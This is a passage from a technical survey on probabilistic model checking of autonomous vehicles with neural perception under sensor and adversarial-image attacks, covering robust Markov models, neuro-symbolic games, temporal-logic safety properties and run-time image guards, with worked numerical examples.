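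*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate allowances are too pessimistic. Separate allowances form a cube around the original probabilities, while a limit on the sum of squares forms a ball. In many dimensions, most of the cube's volume lies near its corners, outside the ball. At a corner, every probability deviates by its full allowance at once, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, 2012) makes a similar case for limiting the number of states that deviate, because few are likely to deviate together if each does so independently with a small probability.

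Both arguments are about chance, but an attacker deliberately aims for the corner, and malicious software that can shift one miss probability can probably shift all three. A joint budget therefore has to follow from how the attack works, as does a limit on the number of spoiled images.

Joint budgets also make the worst case harder to compute. When each state has its own allowance, the checker can find the worst probabilities one state at a time. A joint budget links the states, because the more the attacker changes the probabilities in one state, the less they can change them in the others. Kumar and colleagues note that finding the worst case is NP-hard for general joint limits, even if the policy is fixed, but they develop algorithms for budgets such as a limit on the sum of squares. Oakley and colleagues leave joint budgets to future work.

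### Separate choices or one shared parameter

One cause can shift several probabilities together. Suppose an attacker can darken or brighten the camera image. A darker image makes the network miss more obstacles but raise fewer false alarms, and a brighter one does the opposite. The car looks once at an empty stretch of road and once at an obstacle, and without an attack it errs with probability 0.1 each time.

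Let x, between −0.1 and 0.1, be the effect of the attack. The miss probability is then 0.1 + x and the false-alarm probability is 0.1 − x, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − (0.9 − x)(0.9 + x) = 0.19 + x²

This is at most 0.20. If the model instead lets the attacker choose the two probabilities separately, both rise to 0.2 and the result is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which no brightness setting can produce.

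Choosing the parameter separately in each state never gives a lower risk than using one shared value from the same range. It gives a higher risk only if no single value is worst in every state. In the original braking example, one value is worst in every state, so both versions give a risk of 0.008.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that reaches its target with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.175. An interval chain lets p and 1 − p vary independently, which gives a bound of 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. To show that the probability stays below 0.2, parameter lifting divides the range of p and checks an interval chain for each part. The bound is 0.196 for p up to 0.4, which is low enough, but 0.252 for the rest, so that part must be divided again. The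 number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and Jansen and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about 15 parameters when the shared parameters strongly affect the result.

The extra precision also makes checking harder in theory. Heck and colleagues point out that checking an interval chain takes polynomial time, whereas checking a chain with shared parameters is as hard as deciding that a polynomial in many variables has no real root.

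Sharing can also help a controller. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one action leads to a good state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. A controller that doesn't know p can choose each action half the time at random and reach the good state with probability 0.5 whatever p is. If each action had its own unknown probability, the worst-case probability would be 0. Grand-Clément uses the standard term "rectangular" for models with separate choices.

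### Tying ε to a real attack

Oakley and colleagues mostly used values of ε between 0.05 and 0.5. They suggest that ε could reflect what an attacker can physically do, or can do without being noticed, but they did not measure it for any attack. Their case studies contain no perception network, and they describe the connection with adversarial images as intuitive rather than formal. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) does connect false perceptions with altered transition probabilities, but there the attacker misleads a learning agent about how its environment behaves without changing the environment.

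A neural network verifier can supply an ε for the model. If an attacker can change the network's output for at most a fraction ε of the images in state s, then no entry of the perception abstraction α(s, ŝ), and no transition probability that depends on it, can change by more than ε. In the braking car's test of 1,000 images, the verifier did not certify 100 detections, so ε = 0.1.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a related definition, probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over its inputs. But the model needs this probability for each state. If only 1% of all images show a nearby obstacle, a network that is robust on 99% of images may be vulnerable on every image that shows one. Certifying enough images in each state is laborious, and verifiers scale poorly to large networks,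 which helps explain why studies often assume an ε instead.

Another route is to add random noise to the input before the network processes it. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use such noise to guarantee a minimum level of reward under attack. The same idea can bound a detection probability. Suppose the braking car's network detects the obstacle with probability 0.9 when every pixel receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the attacker's change to the image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.44σ, the detection probability stays at or above

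Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.44) ≈ 0.80

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A limit on the image has thus become an ε of 0.1. Li and colleagues limit the total change over all time steps instead of the change at each one. If the three changes together may have a length of only 0.44σ, the worst collision probability is about 0.0035 instead of 0.008.

The bound of 0.008 holds only if the miss probability stays at or below 0.2 at each look, whatever happened at the earlier ones. An ε estimated from average error rates doesn't ensure this, because an attack that succeeds at one look can be more likely to succeed at the next.

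## Can the neural network itself stay in the model?

A perception abstraction averages the network's errors over many inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs cause them. The alternative is to keep the trained network in the model and have the checker compute its output in every state. The tool COOL-MC does this for policy networks whose input is a short list of whole numbers. A perception network usually takes continuous inputs, such as positions, so a checker can't go through them one by one.

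Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, solve this problem for games between two players, which they call agents. The games are "neuro-symbolic" because they combine neural networks for perception with ordinary written rules for everything else. Each agent has three components:

- The **local state** is what the agent keeps track of about itself, such as its speed or the parking spot it is heading for.
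- The **percept** is the latest output of its network, from a finite list of classes.
- The **perception function** maps the local states and the state of the environment to a percept. It runs the network and picks the class with the highest score.

The environment's state is a list of real numbers, such as the coordinates of two cars. At each step, both agents choose an action at the same time. Their local states change at random, the environment moves by a fixed rule, and the networks produce new percepts. For a joint action a, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

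δ(s, a)(s′) = δ₁(s₁, a)(loc₁′) · δ₂(s₂, a)(loc₂′)

if the environment and the percepts in s′ are the ones that the movement rule and the networks produce, and 0 otherwise. Here s₁ and s₂ are the agents' states before the step, and loc₁′ and loc₂′ are their new local states. The formula contains no error rate, because the same input always produces the same percept.

### From a network to regions

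A network with finitely many outputs divides the environment into regions within which its output is constant. The set of inputs that produce a given output is the pre-image of that output.

Take a tiny network that reads the distance x between a car and an obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and classifies it as "near", "middle" or "far". Its one hidden neuron computes h = max(0, x − 10). This is a ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron, which outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The three scores are

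near: 8  middle: h  far: 2h − 31

Up to 10 metres, h is 0 and "near" has the highest score. Beyond that, h = x − 10, so "middle" overtakes "near" at 18 metres and "far" overtakes "middle" at 41 metres. The pre-images are therefore 0–18, 18–41 and 41–60 metres.

The same procedure works for larger ReLU networks. Once we fix which neurons are on, every score is a linear function of the input, so comparing two scores gives a linear inequality. The regions are therefore polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides.

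### Value iteration over regions

Suppose the designer wanted thresholds of 20 and 40 metres, and training produced 18 and 41. The car advances 20 metres if the network outputs "far" and 10 metres if it outputs "middle". If it outputs "near", the car brakes, which takes 10 metres. With the intended thresholds, a car that starts more than 10 metres away always has room to stop. With the learned thresholds, a car at 19 metres gets the output "middle", advances to 9 metres and brakes too late.

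Let a backup radar stop the car with probability 0.5 before each advance. Value iteration starts with a crash probability of 1 below 10 metres and 0 elsewhere. In each round, it finds the points from which the car can enter a region with a positive value, and splits the regions there:

| Round | New region | Next region | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18–20 m | Below 10 m | 0.5 |
| 2 | 28–30 m | 18–20 m | 0.25 |
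| 3 | 38–40 m | 28–30 m | 0.125 |
| 3 | 48–50 m | 28–30 m | 0.125 |
| 4 | 58–60 m | 38–40 m | 0.0625 |

A fifth round changes nothing. The checker stores only a dozen intervals, but the value function is exact for infinitely many distances. By contrast, a confusion matrix with the classes "near", "middle" and "far" would assign the same risk at 55 metres as at 59, although the true probabilities are 0 and 0.0625. It would also treat repeated errors as independent, even though the network would be wrong all ten times if the car waited at 19 metres and looked ten times.

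An attacker can be part of the same model. If the attacker can increase the distance the network reads by up to one metre, the network may output "middle" from 17 metres instead of 18, and each dangerous strip grows from two metres to three. Computing this requires only the network and the limit on the attack, not an error rate.

When two agents have opposite goals, each round also has to solve a small game. Yan and colleagues use discounted rewards, where a reward k steps in the future counts βᵏ times its amount, for a discount factor β between 0 and 1. One round replaces the value function V by

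V′(s) = max over u₁ of min over u₂ of E[ r(s, a) + β · V(s′) ]

where u₁ and u₂ are the agents' probabilities for their actions, r is the reward and E is the expected value. If the environment's movement rule and the rewards also divide the space into finitely many regions, V′ is constant on each new region. The checker therefore solves the game at one point per region and uses the answer for the whole region.

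Yan and colleagues tried this on two cars competing for parking spots in a square of side 4. They first used a simple perception function with straight boundaries at whole numbers. The computation took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, and ended with 4,096 regions in each of the first car's two local states, the product of two 8 × 8 grids. For a network with ten hidden neurons, they computed the regions but reported no strategy.

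From one area where a crash was unavoidable, the best strategy was to drive away from the parking spot, because discounting reduces the penalty for a later crash. The model counts a crash when the perception function places both cars in the same grid cell, so with a real network, a perception error would change what counts as a crash.

### Running the network only where the game goes

A checker can avoid computing regions if the game starts from one known state and lasts a fixed number of steps. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) list every state the game can reach and run the network on each. This method works for any type of network but proves nothing about other starting states.

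Their main example has two aircraft on a possible collision course. Nine networks advise the pilots whether to climb or descend. Each network has nine outputs and four inputs: the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, each pilot then chooses among three accelerations, so the pilots have nine joint choices per second. That gives 59,049 sequences of choices after five seconds and about 3.5 billion after ten.

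The pilots in this study don't have opposite goals. Yan and colleagues looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither pilot gains by changing strategy alone. They found that these strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than strategies computed by treating the pilots as opponents.

### One player sees only the network's output

In both of these studies, strategies may depend on the true state of the environment. The network therefore affects only things like rewards or the available actions, and a strategy can ignore its mistakes. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) removes this advantage from one player, who sees only its own local state and percept, while the opponent sees everything.

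The first player has to act on a belief, here a probability distribution over the environment's states. Yan and colleagues store it as a list of points with weights, called particles. Suppose the car's network outputs "middle", and the car considers distances of 19, 25 and 35 metres equally likely. After an advance of 10 metres, these become 9, 15 and 25. If the network now outputs "near", the car drops the last point and gives the other two a probability of 0.5 each. If it outputs "middle", the distance must be 25 metres. In general, the new belief is

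b′(x′) = Pr(new percept and x′) / Pr(new percept)

with both probabilities computed from the old belief, the player's action and an assumed strategy for the opponent.

The belief uses the network's learned thresholds, not the intended ones. After the output "middle", the intended threshold of 20 metres would rule out a distance of 19 metres, but the learned threshold of 18 leaves it possible, so the car may brake earlier. A strategy computed this way can therefore compensate for some of the network's systematic errors.

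### Lower and upper bounds

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the algorithm doesn't compute the game's value exactly. It keeps a lower and an upper bound and narrows the gap between them.

Suppose the car earns up to 10 points for stopping close to the obstacle and nothing if it crashes. It believes that the distance is 19 or 25 metres, with probability 0.5 each:

| Plan | From 19 m | From 25 m | Average |
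|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Advance 10 metres, then brake | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Best plan if the distance were known | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

The car can guarantee 6.5 points by braking at once, so 6.5 is a lower bound. The upper bound is 9.5, the average it would get if it knew the distance. Finding a better plan raises the lower bound, and analysing more beliefs lowers the upper bound.

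The algorithm of Yan and colleagues stores the lower bound as a set Γ of functions. Each function g gives the reward that one plan guarantees from each state, and is constant on each of a finite number of polytopes. For a belief with points xᵢ and weights κᵢ,

lower bound = max over g in Γ of Σ κᵢ · g(xᵢ)

The upper bound comes from a list of beliefs that the algorithm has already analysed. If a new belief is a mixture of these, its value is at most the same mixture of their upper bounds. If it only resembles a mixture, the algorithm adds a penalty for the difference.

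This method is a form of heuristic search value iteration. It follows the actions and percepts that contribute most to the gap between the upper and lower bounds, improves both bounds at the beliefs along the way, then returns to the start and repeats. Yan and colleagues prove that the gap at the initial belief eventually falls below any chosen ε. If a user stops the algorithm earlier, the bounds are still valid but wider.

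### Why the opponent knows everything

A fully informed opponent can do anything that a less informed one can, by ignoring the extra information. So any reward the first player can guarantee against the informed opponent is also guaranteed against a pedestrian who can't see the network's output. The true expected reward may be much higher, because few pedestrians try to walk exactly where a classifier fails.

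This assumption also makes the game easier to solve. An opponent who sees the first player's percepts and actions can work out that player's belief directly. If neither player saw everything, each would need a belief about the other's belief, then a belief about that, and so on.

The drone games with delayed actions also hide the true state from one side, but they do it by reordering the moves in a finite model that has no neural network.

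The guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who puts a sticker on the camera, unless the modeller adds that as an action.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

The 2023 study has two examples. In the first, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian may step into the road or turn back. A ReLU network takes the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the car (four numbers) as input and classifies the pedestrian as "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. Yan and colleagues trained the network on PIE, a public video dataset of pedestrians. The car has eleven possible speeds and can accelerate, brake or keep its speed.

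The pre-images had irregular boundaries that a regular grid would fit poorly. The network usually output "unlikely" for a pedestrian who stood still or moved away from the road.

In simulations, the pedestrian crossed and the car followed the computed strategy. When the network recognised the pedestrian's intention early, the car avoided a crash. From another starting point, the network recognised the intention much later, and the algorithm could not find a strategy that was always safe.

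### A pursuer that misjudges its own position

In the second example, a pursuer chases an evader in a square of side 3. The pursuer's network takes the pursuer's two true coordinates as input, has one hidden layer of 14 neurons, and outputs one of nine grid cells. The pursuer can't see the evader, but the evader sees both positions. The pursuer earns 100 points for each step in which the two are in the same cell.

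Yan and colleagues trained a precise network, with pre-images made up of 48 polytopes, and a coarser one with 50. In a simulation with the coarser network, the pursuer was in the central cell but its network placed it in a corner, and the network was wrong again one step later. Because the pursuer chose its moves based on the reported cell, it never searched some parts of the square, and the evader went there and stayed. A table of average error rates, with a new random error at each step, would not have revealed this permanent hiding place.

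The algorithm's bounds for both examples were as follows, where "starting points" is the number of points in the initial belief:

| Game | Starting points | β | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.7 | 620.54 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 0.7 | 526.34 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.8 | 805.92 | 1000.00 | 120 |
| Pursuit | 1 | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
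| Pursuit | 1 | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| Pursuit | 2 | 0.7 | 4.53 | 11.57 | 120 |
| Pursuit | 1 | 0.8 | 9.88 | 16.29 | 120 |
| Pursuit | 1 | 0.9 | 22.39 | 58.91 | 120 |
| Pursuit, coarser network | 1 | 0.99 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 |
| Two pursuers | 1 | 0.7 | 14.13 | 39.94 | 120 |

Only the run with the coarser network finished before its time limit, because the pursuer could reach fewer regions. That run used a different discount factor from the others, so the table doesn't show how much the coarser network lowered the pursuer's value. For the precise network with β = 0.7, the value lies between 5.28 and 6.63. A single certain capture after eight steps would be worth about the same (100 · 0.7⁸ = 5.8), so the pursuer can't guarantee much reward.

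The pedestrian results are harder to interpret. The paper defines the reward as −200 for each step in a crash and 0 otherwise, which can't produce the positive values it reports. Those values fit a scale on which each step without a crash has a reward of 200, since 200 / (1 − 0.7) = 666.67. On that scale, the bound in the first row means that crashes reduce the total by at most 666.67 − 620.54 = 46.13. But a one-step crash that is certain to happen after five steps would reduce it by only 200 · 0.7⁵ = 33.6, so the bound doesn't rule it out. Yan and colleagues chose starts from which the car should be able to avoid a crash, but two hours of computation did not prove that it can.

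Using one or two starting points is also a strong simplification. With one starting point, the car knows exactly where the pedestrian is at first, and becomes uncertain only because it can't see what the pedestrian does next.

Running the algorithm for longer has diminishing returns. In the pursuit game, it completed 169 rounds in the first 15 minutes and only 95 more by the two-hour limit. Each round adds functions and beliefs, which make the next round's optimisation problems larger. The operations on polytopes are also slow.

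### Choosing moves during the game

A follow-up study, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024), reduces the work of using a strategy once the bounds exist. It computes each move when the player needs it instead of storing a complete strategy. The partially informed player keeps its current belief and one function that records the reward it can still guarantee. At each step, the player solves one linear program to find a move that preserves this guarantee.

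The player doesn't know how the opponent chooses its moves, so it updates its belief as if each move were equally likely. The resulting probabilities may be wrong, but the belief always includes the true state. Yan and colleagues prove that the player still comes within ε of the game's value at the initial belief.

They again tested this on a pursuit game. The method still needs the lower bound from the slow algorithm, so it doesn't make larger networks feasible.

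### Exact errors, small inputs

The number of regions can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Each of the 14 hidden neurons in the pursuer's network switches on or off across a straight line in the square, and 14 lines divide the square into at most 106 regions. With 14 or more inputs, 14 neurons could produce 2¹⁴ = 16,384 regions. TaxiNet, the taxiway network, takes 216,000 numbers per image as input.

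Even a much faster algorithm would need a model of the input, and nobody can write down exactly how light and weather affect a camera image. The pedestrian study avoids this problem because its network takes positions as input, not images. In a real car, another network would first have to find the pedestrian in the video, and the model includes no errors from that step. A modeller can add random measurement errors to the environment, but then has to estimate their probabilities from data, as with a confusion matrix.

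For now, keeping the network in the model suits small networks that read a few physical quantities, such as those that advise pilots. For a network that reads images, a perception abstraction is still the practical choice, although it loses detail about the errors that an opponent could exploit. A model could also combine the two approaches by using a table of error rates to represent the camera and the pedestrian detector, while keeping the small network that predicts the pedestrian's intention.

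## Which safety and security properties can be stated?

A small change in the formula can change the computed risk several times over, even when the model stays the same. As an example, let an attacker hide the obstacle from the braking car at one of its three looks. A tamper detector notices a hidden look with probability 0.8 and never raises a false alarm. After an alarm, the car brakes before the next look:

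```
[] !stopped & !alarm & missed<3 -> 0.9:(stopped'=true) + 0.1:(missed'=missed+1);
[] !stopped & !alarm & missed<3 & budget>0 ->
     0.8:(missed'=missed+1)&(attacked'=true)&(budget'=budget-1)&(alarm'=true)
   + 0.2:(missed'=missed+1)&(attacked'=true)&(budget'=budget-1);
[] !stopped & alarm & missed<3 -> (stopped'=true);
```

A collision is a state with missed=3, so an alarm at the third look comes too late. The variables "attacked" and "alarm" stay true once they become true. Without them, the checker couldn't distinguish a collision that follows an attack from one that doesn't.

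### Six requirements as formulas

| Requirement | Formula | Labels and counters | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car never collides | Pmax=? [ F collision ] | collision | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| It stops within two looks | Pmin=? [ F<=2 stopped ] | stopped | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| An attack doesn't end in a collision | Pmax=? [ F (attacked & collision) ] | attacked, budget | 0 | 0.01 |
| The alarm sounds before any harm | Pmax=? [ !alarm U (attacked & collision) ] | attacked, alarm | 0 | 0.01 |
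| The car stops soon after an alarm | Pmin=? [ G (alarm => F<=1 stopped) ] | alarm, stopped | 1 | 0.992 |
| A collision is expensive to cause | R{"cost"}min=? [ F collision ] | a cost for each action | 1,000 | 110 |

For a longer mission, the deadline and the safety requirement usually go into one formula, such as "!hazard U<=100 goal". *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018) instead writes a drone's task as "G !obstacle & F target". This formula also forbids hitting an obstacle after reaching the target, which the "until" formula allows.

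The formula for a timely alarm counts every attacked run that ends in a collision with no *earlier* alarm. The similar formula "F (attacked & collision & !alarm)" has a maximum probability of only 0.002, because it counts an alarm at the moment of the collision as a success. Requiring "P>=0.8 [ F alarm ]" would also be wrong, because it fails whenever the attacker does nothing.

The recovery formula holds with probability 0.992 because an attacker who waits for the third look has a 0.01 · 0.8 = 0.008 probability of causing an alarm without a recovery.

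The last row uses the operator R, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe for expected costs and rewards. It also needs a different version of the model, in which the car makes one approach after another and the attacker has no fixed budget. Each hidden look adds 10 units to the attacker's cost, and waiting through each approach adds 1. Hiding only the third look minimizes the expected cost. The car reaches a third look on one approach in 100, so the expected cost is 100 units for waiting plus 10 for a single attack.

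Costs are easy to get wrong. If waiting had no cost, the minimum expected cost of causing a collision would be 0, because the car eventually collides without any attack. In the original model, with one approach and one hidden look, the minimum is infinite, because PRISM assigns an infinite cost to any strategy that might never reach the target, and no strategy in that model is certain to cause a collision. Neither value measures how well the car is protected. An expected cost is also different from a budget, because a budget limits the attacker on every run and not just on average.

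### What a controller can ensure

In the table, only the attacker has choices. If the designer leaves the car's decisions open too, the formula needs a prefix for the car:

```
<<car>> P>=0.99 [ !collision U stopped ]
```

This is a formula of rPATL, the logic behind the game queries of PRISM-games. It means:

there is a strategy for the car such that, for every strategy of the attacker, Pr(!collision U stopped) ≥ 0.99

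Reversing the order gives "for every strategy of the attacker, there is a strategy for the car". This requirement is weaker because the car can choose its strategy to suit the attacker's.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose the car must rely on either its camera or its radar, the attacker can jam one of them, and the car collides if it relies on the jammed one. Whichever side chooses second, having seen the other's choice, always wins. If they choose at the same time, as in matching pennies, the car can pick each sensor with equal probability and avoid a collision with probability 0.5, whatever the attacker does. Modelling simultaneous choices as alternating turns therefore gives 0 or 1 instead of 0.5, depending on who moves first. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) extends rPATL to simultaneous choices, where the checker solves a small matrix game in each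 state.

Such games always have a value, but according to *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010), a player may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it. A formula whose probability threshold equals the value can then be false, although it is true for every lower threshold.

Niu and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which the controller commits to a strategy and the attacker observes it before responding. The attacker may learn that the car uses each sensor half the time, but not which one it will use next, so the car still gets 0.5. They also model human attackers who misjudge the odds by taking a weighted average of the true odds and an even split. With equal weights, an attacker would think a car that uses its camera 80% of the time uses it only 65% of the time. A guarantee that depends on this mistake doesn't hold against an attacker who calculates correctly.

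In ordinary rPATL, the car's strategy may use hidden variables such as "attacked". Berthon and colleagues study a logic whose strategies depend only on observations. If these strategies have unlimited memory, checking the logic's properties is undecidable even in systems without randomness. The paper therefore limits the memory, which makes the problem decidable even when the transition probabilities may vary within given bounds.

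### Comparing runs with and without an attack

The formula "F (attacked & collision)" also covers collisions that would have happened without the attack. Its probability is 0.01, but the network would have missed the obstacle at all three looks with probability 0.001 anyway, so the attack adds only 0.009. To state this increase as a property, we have to compare the system under attack with the same system when it isn't attacked.

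Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, make such comparisons for models that combine software steps with differential equations and have no probabilities. Normally, a sensed value such as the speed v_s is a copy of the physical value v_p. An attack replaces the copy with an arbitrary value:

v_s := v_p becomes v_s := \*

They define two properties:

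- **Robust safety:** if the system is safe without the attack, it is also safe with it.
- **Robustness of high-integrity state:** for every run under attack, there is a run without it in which chosen critical variables have the same values after every control cycle.

If an attacker can control only one speed sensor, a car is robustly safe when it takes a majority vote of three sensors, but not when it relies on a single one. Majority voting also works for anti-lock brakes, where an attacker can falsify the wheel speed with a magnetic device near the sensor. High-integrity state is a property for a different kind of question, such as whether a hacked cabin thermometer can affect the car's speed. Xiang and colleagues proved that it can't in their model, even though temperature and acceleration commands travel over the same internal bus.

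An engineer can sometimes prove robust safety without being able to prove safety. Xiang and colleagues show this with MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty angle sensor. They left the aircraft's flight dynamics unspecified and compared only the angle that reaches MCAS with and without an attack. They concluded that the system is robustly safe against an attack on one sensor if it compares both sensors and sets the angle to zero when they disagree. But their model without an attack already lets one sensor return any value, so a disagreement between the sensors doesn't count as new harm. Robust safety also holds trivially for a system that is unsafe even without an attack.

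One of their proof methods, self-composition, puts two copies of the program side by side, with only one under attack, and proves that the critical variables stay equal between the copies if they start equal. Both copies have to share every choice that the attacker can't influence, such as when the driver brakes. Otherwise, the copies could differ just because the driver behaved differently.

### Why PCTL is not enough

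PCTL can compare a probability with a fixed number, but not with another probability. A user can require a collision probability below 0.001 without an attack and below 0.01 with one, but can't require that an attack raise the probability by at most 0.01. A single run can't supply the comparison either, because an attack either happens in it or doesn't. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out the same limitation in logics without probabilities, which describe each run separately. Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties.

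Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extend PCTL to such properties for Markov chains. Suppose the attacker always hides the third look, and the chain has a starting state labelled "hostile" for this attack and one labelled "clean" for none. The requirement is then

∀σ ∀σ′: (clean at σ and hostile at σ′) ⇒ P(F collision from σ′) − P(F collision from σ) ≤ 0.01

It holds because the difference is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. Robustness definitions that limit how much an attack may change a probability have the same form.

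The logic can also express that a system keeps a secret. In an example by Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, one thread counts down from a secret number and then sets a public variable to 2, while another sets it to 1. A scheduler picks a thread at random for each step. If the secret is 0, the final value is 1 with probability 1/4. If the secret is 5, the countdown takes longer and the probability falls to 1/4096. Someone who watches many runs can therefore learn about the secret, although no single run reveals it.

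HyperPCTL also uses self-composition. Each state of the combined chain is a pair of original states, so 1,000 states become 1,000,000 pairs. The transition probabilities are products, which makes the two copies independent, and that isn't always what an engineer wants. The probability that a clean run stops and an independent hostile run ends in a collision is 0.999 · 0.01 = 0.00999. To get the share of drives that the attack turns from a safe stop into a collision, which is 0.009, the modeller has to give both copies the same random outcomes from the network.

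In an MDP, the comparison must also cover schedulers. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) gives a formula for whether entering the opposite lane when another car is approaching increases the risk of an accident. The formula states that there are two schedulers that differ only in this action, and that the one that takes it has a higher accident probability. Replacing the action with "attack" tests whether an attack can raise the risk while everything else stays the same.

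No algorithm can decide every formula of Dimitrova and colleagues' logic, so they offer one procedure for proving properties and another for refuting them. To prove that a property holds for all pairs of schedulers, they check it for a single combined scheduler whose choices can depend on both runs, and which can therefore do more than any pair. To refute it, they search for a counterexample among schedulers with limited memory.

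Comparing just two reachability probabilities is much easier. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference between them as an expected reward, with +1 for reaching one target and −1 for reaching the other, and computes its maximum and minimum in polynomial time. This method can check the requirement that no two schedulers give collision probabilities more than ε apart. For the car, where the attacker's choices make up the scheduler, the requirement holds for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 0.005.

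Their main example is von Neumann's method for making a fair coin from a biased one, which draws two bits, uses the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. If the probability of a 0 may vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from bit to bit, the result isn't exactly fair, but the checker proved that the probabilities of the two outcomes differ by at most 0.05. This is relevant to a car that chooses its sensor at random, because an attacker may tamper with the random bits.

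### Properties that mislead

A vehicle that never moves satisfies "G !collision" with probability 1. Adding a second requirement, that the vehicle must arrive, helps only if the same strategy has to meet both. Suppose a vehicle at a junction can wait forever or cross, and crossing succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends in a collision. The designer wants the vehicle to avoid a collision with probability at least 0.99 and to arrive with probability at least 0.9. Each requirement is achievable when checked separately, the first by waiting and the second by crossing. But a vehicle that arrives with probability 0.9 avoids a collision with probability at most 0.953. A multi-objective query checks whether a single strategy can meet several requirements, so it would reveal this conflict.

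Niu and colleagues address cases where an attacker makes it impossible to meet every requirement by giving each task a reward and maximising the expected total. The designer has to choose the rewards carefully, because if avoiding a collision earns 10 points and each of eleven errands earns 1, a controller may allow a collision to complete the errands.

Formulas can also fail to match their descriptions. Niu and colleagues translate "first region A, then B, then C" as F(A ∧ (F B ∧ F C)), but a patrol that visits A, then C, then B satisfies this formula too. The correct version is F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)).

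*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty system that meets the standard requirement. Processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge. The standard requirement is that exactly one token eventually remains, with probability 1. A ring in which one process never passes its token on meets this requirement, but that process ends up keeping the only token forever. Requiring all processes to have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often exposes the fault.

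A low average risk can hide a state in which the attacker always wins. In the braking model, an attacker who still has a hidden look left after two misses can cause a collision with certainty. The requirement "P<0.02 [ F collision ]" holds at the start of an approach only because the car rarely gets that far. Somebody who watches a thousand approaches will see about ten cars in this state, and can make every one of them collide. A stricter requirement is

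```
P>=1 [ G (!collision => P<=0.5 [ F collision ]) ]
```

This property requires the remaining risk to be at most 0.5 in every state a run can reach before a collision. The car violates it with the attacker but satisfies it without one, since its highest risk is then 0.1, at the last look.

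## How are the models used to design safer controllers and monitors?

When model checking shows that a system is too likely to fail, the designer can retrain the network, or keep it and add a component that detects doubtful outputs or blocks any action that would be dangerous if the output were wrong. The designer can then use the model to calculate how much safer the whole system becomes. Some methods also use the model to help choose the controller's rules.

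### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard to TaxiNet that checks every image before the controller uses the network's output. To build it, they recorded the activity of neurons in three of the network's layers on 5,554 images. A decision-tree learner then searched for patterns that occurred only when the network's distance estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or its heading estimate by more than 5 degrees. One such pattern covered 755 images. The guard rejects any new image that matches one of the patterns that covered the most images.

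Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Heading accuracy was 76% on these images, compared with 70% on the full test set, and distance accuracy was 66%, compared with 62%. The weakest heading class, "right", improved the most, with the network's probability of recognising it rising from 0.516 to 0.632.

If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after M rejections in a row. The program sets M to 10:

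```
[] pc=0 & i<M -> 0.179:(i'=i+1)&(v'=0) + 0.821:(i'=0)&(v'=1)&(pc'=1);
```

The variable v records whether the image passed and i counts the rejections. The error tables in the rest of the model now come only from images that passed. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting probabilities as curves, which are lower with the guard. Working through their program for three moves gives these values:

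| Event within three moves | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Aircraft turns too far | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Raising heading accuracy by six percentage points halves the risk because the aircraft is in danger only after several errors, and the guard makes most of those errors less likely.

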